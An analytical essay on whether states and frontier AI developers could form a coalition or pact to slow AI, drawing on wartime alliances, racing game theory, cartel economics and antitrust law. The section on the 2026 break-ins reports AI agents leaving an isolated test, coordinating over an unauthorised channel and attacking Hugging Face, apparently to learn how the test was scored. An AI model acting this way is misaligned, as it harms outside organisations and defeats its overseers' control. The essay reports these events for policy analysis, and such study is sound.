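### Early signs of an exit

Secret contacts with the adversary are the most obvious warning of a separate deal, but they are easy to misread. In early 1945 American officials met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss a German surrender in Italy, and Stalin accused his allies of negotiating behind his back, although the United States was not planning to leave the war. Members can avoid some of these false alarms by agreeing to report every approach from the adversary. A partner that then learns of an unreported contact has better reason to worry. Such reporting would have been easier for the rulers at Chaumont, who were travelling together, than for Stalin and Roosevelt.

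A new government may not share its predecessor's fears or feel bound by its promises. Russia left the coalition against Prussia in 1762 after Empress Elizabeth died, because her successor, Peter III, admired the Prussian king. Mello describes in *Paths towards Coalition Defection* how Spain's new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, announced an immediate withdrawal from the American-led coalition in Iraq in April 2004. Zapatero had promised during his campaign to bring the troops home, so Spain's partners had some warning. Coalition members would do well to talk to opposition parties before they take office, and to put obligations into domestic law where possible.

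Losses that fall mainly on one member also endanger a coalition, especially if that member blames its partners. In 1799 Austria moved its main army out of Switzerland before enough Russian troops had arrived to replace it. The French defeated the Russians at Zurich that September, and Tsar Paul soon withdrew from the coalition. Partners that see such a quarrel coming can send the member reinforcements or money, or give it a less exposed task. If they wait until it starts asking the adversary for terms, they will probably have to provide much more help.

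## Judging whether AI is a shared threat

A coalition to restrain AI needs members that fear the same danger enough to give up something valuable. Most proposals put the United States and China at its centre, because the two countries lead in developing the most capable AI systems. Both governments say that AI carries risks, but they disagree on which matter most, and neither has accepted that it should slow down.

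### The wartime analogy

MIRI wants an agreement to halt the advance of AI until people know how to safely build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. MIRI expects superintelligence to escape human control and destroy everyone, including whoever built it. If governments saw this as a threat on the scale of Nazi Germany, they would set their rivalry aside, as Churchill did with Stalin, and accept a large cost. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of GDP a year, and MIRI thinks a halt would cost far less.

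MIRI also uses the comparison with war to explain why it asks for more than nonproliferation. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, MIRI's agreement would bind the superpowers as tightly as everyone else. MIRI expects some companies and governments to want the wealth and power of superintelligence so much that no threat could deter them, so the coalition would have to make unsafe development impossible. Not every member would need to be convinced at the start. MIRI finds it plausible that either the United States or China would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other would have enough doubt to hesitate.

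MIRI concedes that the threat may not be clear, external or defeatable. It replies that the danger will become clearer, it hopes in time, and that people can imagine a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a hostile foreign country that they could defeat. The second reply is weak because imagining a victory doesn't show that one is possible. Even a successful halt would not leave a defeated enemy. Members would have to keep preventing something that had not happened, possibly for decades, and none of the seven coalitions on MIRI's list lasted much more than ten years.

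Calling the threat "external" obscures a bigger difference, which is that the prospective members of an AI coalition are building the AI themselves, whereas Britain was not building the German army. A partner's progress would therefore alarm each member more than anything an outsider did.

AI also offers large rewards. A government that could control superintelligence might cure diseases, grow very rich and dominate its rivals, whereas no member of the wartime alliance hoped to acquire the Wehrmacht. Coalition members also disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. Germany's invasion in June 1941 showed Stalin that it was dangerous, but nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a system that doesn't exist yet. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players failed to cooperate even when they were unsure only about the threshold that would trigger a known disaster.

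### When racing stops paying

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Advocates of racing think the first country to control AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all the others. The table gives one country's payoffs as the advocates see them and as the paper revises them.

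| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to its advocates | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revision | 3 | 1 |

On the advocates' numbers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 2 to a 1 because a race makes several catastrophes more likely. They list loss of control of AI, preventive war by a country that fears being left behind, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want.

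They lower the value of winning from 4 to 3 because winning may bring less than advocates expect. Domination may require a lead of many steps, and a rival only a few steps behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. AI that rapidly improves itself could produce a huge lead, but it would also be harder to control.

They ask readers to trust only the ranking of these payoffs. The revised ranking depends on a tie, because if winning alone is worth even slightly more than 3, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. But a lone racer might also cause a disaster, which would reduce its payoff to less than 3.

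Even after the revision, a country whose rival is racing does better by racing too (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. In 2025 they saw no true race yet, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems.

Rankings can't show how likely disaster must be before racing is no longer worthwhile, so here is an invented example with probabilities. Two equally capable countries each get 50 if both hold back and develop AI slowly. If either races, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get −400. A lone racer always wins, and two racers are equally likely to win.

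Let *p* be the chance of disaster when one country races. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p*, which falls below 50 once *p* is above 10%. If the rival is already racing, holding back is worth −400*p*, because the country loses the race and still faces the risk of disaster. If a second racer makes both countries hurry and raises the risk to 1.5*p*, joining the race is worth 50(1 − 1.5*p*) − 600*p*, which is worse than holding back once *p* is above about 18%.

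| Value of winning | Risk above which racing stops paying if the rival holds back | The same, if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 12% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% |
| 200 | 25% | 29% |

Between the two percentages in each row, the countries are in an assurance game, where each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Below the lower percentage, each will race whatever it expects the other to do. If the second racer added no risk, a country would always do better to race if its rival was racing, however likely disaster was. A fatalistic government, which thinks its own restraint would make no difference, therefore has reason to race against a racing rival even if it thinks AI is dangerous.

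The example also shows that disagreement about the risk can cause a race. Suppose winning is worth 100, and one government puts the risk at 15% while the other puts it at 5%. The first would hold back if the second did, but the second will race, so both do. If better evidence raised the second government's estimate to 15%, both could hold back even with no penalty for racing. But evidence that AI is becoming powerful enough to be dangerous is usually also evidence that it is becoming more valuable. If both governments come to value winning at 200, a 15% risk is no longer enough to make either hold back.

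Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the two states differ in strength. Their model has four main variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, so that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, on the same scale as the safe win;
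- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead.

A state that races gains speed but accepts a risk, *r*, that its AI escapes control if it wins. They set *r* at 15%, loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no risk. Let *L* be the chance that a state would lose if both made the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

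*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/σ))*L* − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(e^(*r*/σ) − 1)*L* − 1.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, they need to trust each other to pause. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9, while keeping *W* at 1 and raising σ to 0.2 reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. A pause is therefore easier to agree on when losing the race is bearable and when neither side can be confident of winning.

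Unequal states can get stuck in a different way. If the leader would win 88% of the time and *C* is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because it sees the leader's pause as a chance to overtake. The laggard would pause only if *C* were at least 3.6.

The model favours a moratorium more than it appears to, because when both states "pause", one of them still wins, safely. It therefore fits slow and careful development better than a halt in which nobody builds superintelligence. The game is also played only once, with a cost that both states know, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is an author of both papers.

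Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. In one of the polls, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and governments' statements in 2026 have been mixed.

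### What governments believe

Britain has come closest to saying that people could lose control. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. In the letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute said it believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It found no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also thought that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

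This is a serious warning from a body that sells no AI, but the sentence Burnham read out gives no probability, so a government could not tell from it whether the risk was nearer 5% or 15%.

President Trump has been much more dismissive. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he described AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". In the same speech he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it (text in The Standard, *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*), so his tone had changed more than his policy.

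Budgets follow a similar pattern. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

China's position is less clear. Its foreign ministry answered Amodei's call by warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Yet China's internet regulator has told officials and companies to watch for AI moving beyond human control. Xi Jinping also told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent that, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

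The September reply is poor evidence that Beijing thinks the danger is small, because Beijing was rejecting more than the call for a slowdown. The question to the ministry also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security, and NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that he wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports to China. Xi's warmer words are not strong evidence of the opposite, because they committed China to nothing.

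In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the side that is ahead should be more willing to pause than the side that is behind. Assuming the United States is ahead, its president should be more willing to pause than China's, but he opposes a pause more openly. He may think the risk is tiny, he may think the prize is enormous, or he may not believe that China would stop. Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy, and his public statements are consistent with all three.

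Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies have also dismissed the companies' warnings as self-serving. The suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford safety rules that would ruin a newcomer, and warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, insisted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

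Coxon's statement is evidence that his colleagues are sincere, but they could still be wrong. The fact that they keep building what they fear doesn't prove much about their sincerity. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than themselves. Meta has not stopped developing it. As the invented example shows, someone who expects rivals to race anyway could sincerely fear AI and still build it.

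### The break-ins of 2026

In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

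*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI testing group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government website.

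These incidents are evidence about loss of control. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered, and their developer took a week to trace it to them. But the tests had given the agents hacking tasks, and nothing suggests that people were unable to shut them down afterwards. A sceptic can fairly describe the incidents as bad security at a few companies. An intelligence agency might draw the opposite conclusion to MIRI's, that agents able to break into a well-known technology company are worth having.

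They changed what governments discuss more than what governments will accept. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and several developers paused some of their work. But about two months after the Hugging Face attack, Trump spoke of a "hoax" and Beijing of "fear-mongering".

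Burnham's warning in November went further, but the break-ins may not be the reason, because the parts of the institute's letter he quoted are about AI companies using AI to build their next models. So MIRI's prediction that the threat will become clearer has had one early test, with a mixed result. The danger became easier to see, but the two governments that matter most still refused to slow down.

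### Three dangers and who would unite against them

"AI risk" can mean at least three things, and a government that fears one of them may care little about the others.

| Danger | Likely members | What they would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | Any state that thinks this likely, including rivals | Their own most advanced development |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | Almost every government | Little, beyond tighter rules on who can use capable systems |
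| A rival uses AI to dominate | Each rival's allies, in opposing blocs | Trade and technology shared with the other bloc |

Misuse is the easiest threat to agree on. Xi told Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Both governments have reason to fear attacks on infrastructure and home-made biological weapons. Burnham said that AI had helped someone attack Britain's welfare ministry in November. But two states can cooperate against criminals and terrorists while racing each other as fast as before. Such an agreement would resemble nuclear nonproliferation, which MIRI considers inadequate for superintelligence.

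Fear of domination by a rival makes it harder to see AI as a shared threat. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* does not list China among the signatories. The next day Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Three days later Xi asked Trump to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. An American official may see the chip rules as protection against Chinese domination, while a Chinese official sees them as an attempt at American domination.

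A single proposal can therefore attract a state by addressing one danger and repel it by posing another. Amodei's proposal combined a slower pace, which might appeal to a Chinese government worried about control, with preserving the American lead, which might put it off.

Governments that fear a rival can still show restraint. The superpowers limited their missiles because each feared the other's. Two governments might do the same with AI if both feared losing an AI race more than they hoped to win it, and if each could check on the other. In one small sign of this, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA found no such promise in any written statement from the talks, and keeping it would not require either country to slow its development of AI.

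## Building a pact among AI developers

While the US and Chinese governments are unwilling to slow down AI development, several frontier AI companies have promised to do so, or to take the first steps. A developer that delays a model loses sales, and the world gains little safety if its competitors carry on, so it would rather they all slow down together. Economists would call such a pact an agreement to restrict output, like a cartel's. The developers say they want time to make AI safe, not higher prices, but they would face a similar temptation to cheat, which economists have studied in hundreds of cartels.

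### How cartels catch cheats, and what ends them

A cartel member usually cheats by secretly cutting its prices. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler explained that the other members can detect this without seeing the cheater's books, by noticing that they are losing customers. Customers also leave for other reasons, so each firm has to judge whether it is losing more than chance would explain.

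Suppose a firm has 1,000 regular customers and normally loses about 100 a year. By chance alone, the number will usually fall between 81 and 119. If a rival's secret discounts raise the losses to 130, the firm has good reason to suspect cheating. But a firm with 100 customers normally loses about ten and could easily lose 13 by chance. Cheating is therefore easier to detect when a few large firms share the market. It is easier still if buyers reveal what they paid, as governments do when they open sealed bids in public.

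In their review *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that the average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating ended some, but new competitors were a bigger problem, as were market changes that forced members to renegotiate their shares. In Levenstein and Suslow's later study of 81 international cartels prosecuted since 1990, antitrust action ended roughly four-fifths. The share is probably lower for cartels in general, because the study included only those that the authorities had caught.

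The makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics, ran a cartel from 1971 to 1999. In its later years they paid a Swiss consultancy, AC-Treuhand, to collect their sales figures and work out which companies had exceeded their quotas. The members didn't have to trust one another's figures or infer cheating from lost customers.

A pact among AI developers might not need to last nearly so long. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The average cartel lasts long enough for that, but many collapse in their first year.

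### Where frontier AI differs

Frontier AI has two of the features that help cartels. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and entering the field is very expensive. Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), and few newcomers could raise that much.

But a developer's output is much harder to observe than a price cut, which has to reach customers to work. A developer can train a better model in secret and use it for its own research for months before anyone outside hears of it. In September, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they had developed. Rivals could easily check a pact to hold back releases, but it would do little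 about the danger that worries Amodei most, which is that AI inside the companies is speeding up the building of its own successors.

Innovation is also fast. The testing group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Developers would soon need to revise any limit they agreed on, and the cartel studies suggest that many agreements fail during renegotiation.

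Finally, a pact would face strong outsiders. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A joint American pause of six months would use up between half and all of that lead. Townhall estimates that Meta's openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so an outsider that close would catch up while the members paused.

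### What the companies promised in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote this policy in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic itself largely judges how big its lead is.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). No system existed to verify this, so the offer to its rivals did not yet commit Anthropic to anything.

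In July, employees of several leading developers signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. The letter made no commitments on behalf of their companies. Fortune (2026) explains that the tools would be used to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

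In his essay of 12 September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would admit outside evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider deal that included China. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take on its own. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

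Sam Altman agreed with him and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but promised nothing comparable. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the plan. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The delay shows that a developer can hold back a model without a pact. But Meta chose when the delay would end, so its rivals could not plan around it.

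On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it morally binding. An auditor can tell a company's board whether its controls work, but the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. That may be why Meta, which saw no need for a slowdown, and Trump, who opposed one, could both sign it.

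Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The delay doesn't depend on what any competitor does. It will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if dissatisfied with its progress on safety.

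UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are still running during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It will also wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, although it had kept releasing models through the autumn.

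Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI did not promise to stop at any particular threshold. It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". As a first step, it decided to publish its models' perplexity over time.

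Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that assigns a probability of one in four to each piece of text that actually comes next has a perplexity of 4. Publishing these scores could let rival developers see each other's progress, much as open bidding lets cartel members see each other's bids. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News.

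Models may divide up text differently, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2²⁰⁰. The first reads it as 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 2², or 4. The second reads it as 50 longer pieces and has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. The second looks far worse, although both predict the passage equally well. Developers could agree on a common text and correct for differences in how models divide it, but each would still decide which of its models to report.

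### "We will if they will"

None of these promises linked one developer's restraint to another's in a way that either could rely on. A conditional commitment, a binding promise to pause only if certain others do, is meant to create that link. Like a treaty's minimum-participation clause, it protects a developer from pausing alone, as long as the developer can tell whether the others have paused.

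Whether developers pause depends on the details of the arrangement. Suppose there are five developers. A will pause whatever the others do, B and C will each pause if two others do, D needs three others and E needs four. If B, C, D and E wait to see who pauses, A pauses alone, because B and C each see only one other developer pausing.

Now suppose they all give their conditions to an outside body that works out who can pause together. A, B and C can start on the same day, because B and C will each have two others pausing with them. That satisfies D, and D joining satisfies E. All five pause without changing their conditions.

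The condition must also specify whose restraint counts. Anthropic's version called for restraint by well-resourced developers in more than one country. If the group includes every company within a year of the lead, a Chinese developer or Meta can block the pact by refusing to join. If it includes only the three leading American companies, they may agree sooner, but the outsiders can overtake them. Amodei's six-week delay is evidence that at least one developer will move first, and it is short enough for Anthropic to withstand if nobody follows.

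### Evaluators inside the companies

A conditional pact needs someone to certify that the condition has been met. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators post supervisors inside large banks for similar reasons.

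In October Anthropic brought in six employees of the evaluator METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR may object to these in public without revealing what was removed.

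Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, has the lowest of three access levels and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

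METR's independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both can be true, but it is still reasonable to want an evaluator with no such ties.

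Anthropic has picked the consulting company Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day they announced the arrangement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they examine and no pay that depends on their findings. An evaluator whose client can end a billion-dollar partnership has a reason to be lenient, even if its contract doesn't tie its pay to its findings. Anthropic itself says that in the long run, funding for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources.

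Even perfectly independent evaluators at Anthropic couldn't tell the company what OpenAI was doing. A pact would need one body with access to every member, as AC-Treuhand had to the peroxide makers' sales figures, and with permission to tell the other members about a breach. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of METR's team there. This restriction protects secrets, but a pact would need a narrow exception for reporting breaches.

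### How strict a pact can be

Deterrence depends on the penalty for cheating multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a pact with a larger penalty can use lighter inspection, which exposes fewer secrets. But honest members then lose more if they are penalized by mistake.

Suppose a developer gains 6 a year from a pact and could gain 20 by breaking it. Inspections that catch every breach would leak secrets worth 16, and lighter inspections would leak proportionately less. Each year there is also a 2% chance that the developer is penalized for a breach it did not commit.

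| Penalty | Chance of detection needed | Cost of leaked secrets | Expected cost of mistaken penalties | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 8 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 160 | 12.5% | 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 320 | 6.25% | 1 | 6.4 | −1.4 |

All four versions deter cheating, but the developer will join only the middle two. If the chance of a mistaken penalty were 3% instead of 2%, the developer would join none of them.

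The September accord avoided the problem by having no penalty, which suits a coalition whose first aim is to get everyone to sign. It could later add duties one at a time, starting with a common format for reporting incidents. But a developer that joined because the terms were easy may leave when they get harder. Private companies also have few ways to impose large penalties on one another, apart from holding deposits that they forfeit if they cheat, and a contract like that would attract antitrust scrutiny.

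### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, whatever their justification. These include agreements to limit output, and Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as such an agreement.

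He applies this to the scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the danger was under control. The scheme would carry little legal risk if each developer decided for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, because there would be no agreement. A formal contract would carry the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would fall in between, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

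The parts that would make a pact work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defection, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists. In the example of the five developers, the law would allow A to pause alone but might forbid a pact under which all five pause.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because most of the people at risk are not the companies' customers. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. A lawsuit in September 2026 alleged that developers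 already had a pact to slow down, so companies have to take this risk seriously whether or not the allegation is true.

Federal enforcers have given AI developers little guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by about August. Ferguson's complaint suggests he wants clearer rules, but it doesn't suggest he would approve a slowdown.

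This uncertainty is the main argument for an antitrust exemption. If lawyers advise against every joint safety measure, companies may give up useful ones that a court would have allowed. Existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An earlier Lawfare article suggested that the antitrust agencies could at least promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

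The argument against an antitrust exemption is that the companies could use it to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the developers to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". If rivals are allowed to discuss how fast each will develop new models, they will learn a lot about one another's products and prices. As AI Central points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold can also influence whether a competitor's model passes it.

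A narrow exemption could answer much of this criticism. It would cover named safety tests and the pauses they trigger, exclude prices and customers, require a government official to attend the meetings, and expire unless Congress renewed it. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that orders developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

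### Who would gain from a law

Critics would object that the leading developers want such a law for their own benefit. This is the argument about regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the regulator that is supposed to regulate it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* traces the argument to Stigler, who also wrote that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they are subject to. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that Anthropic's evaluators become a competitive advantage only if the state forces them on rivals who had not volunteered.

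Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders really believed what they said about the danger, but a sincere company can still propose rules that suit it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, which critics could take as a sign that investors expect restraint to be profitable. But shares move for many reasons in a day, so the rise doesn't establish this.

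The content of the proposed rules is better evidence. Townhall complained that Amodei's first essay left out product liability, which would make Anthropic pay for harm its models cause. In November, Amodei wrote that obeying a federal AI law should not shield companies from such claims, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter rules. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones, which would slow the leaders more than companies without such a model. But Anthropic had privately promoted a bill in Congress that leaked in October, and UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state law. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, while people are arguing about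 AI rules in public, though the leaked bill shows that some of the bargaining is private.

A law could reduce the danger by applying only above a high capability threshold, which would exempt most startups. The burden would then fall on companies such as Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit last year and can afford an auditor. An agency with its own budget, rather than the companies being examined, could choose the evaluators.

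Amodei's main reply to the charge is that regulation also covers companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. The events of the autumn support him. Zuckerberg didn't want an industry-wide slowdown, Musk expected research to continue, and nothing in the accord could have made either change course. Only a law can bind a developer that refuses to join, but an American law would not bind one in China.

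## Building an agreement among states to restrain AI

Limiting AI developers in both the United States and China requires either that the two governments agree or that one be able to hold the other back. Proposals for international action on AI differ over which to attempt.

### Four designs

MIRI proposes a coalition that includes both rivals, the United States and China. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have them lead a worldwide halt to developing more capable general-purpose AI but let people keep using existing systems.

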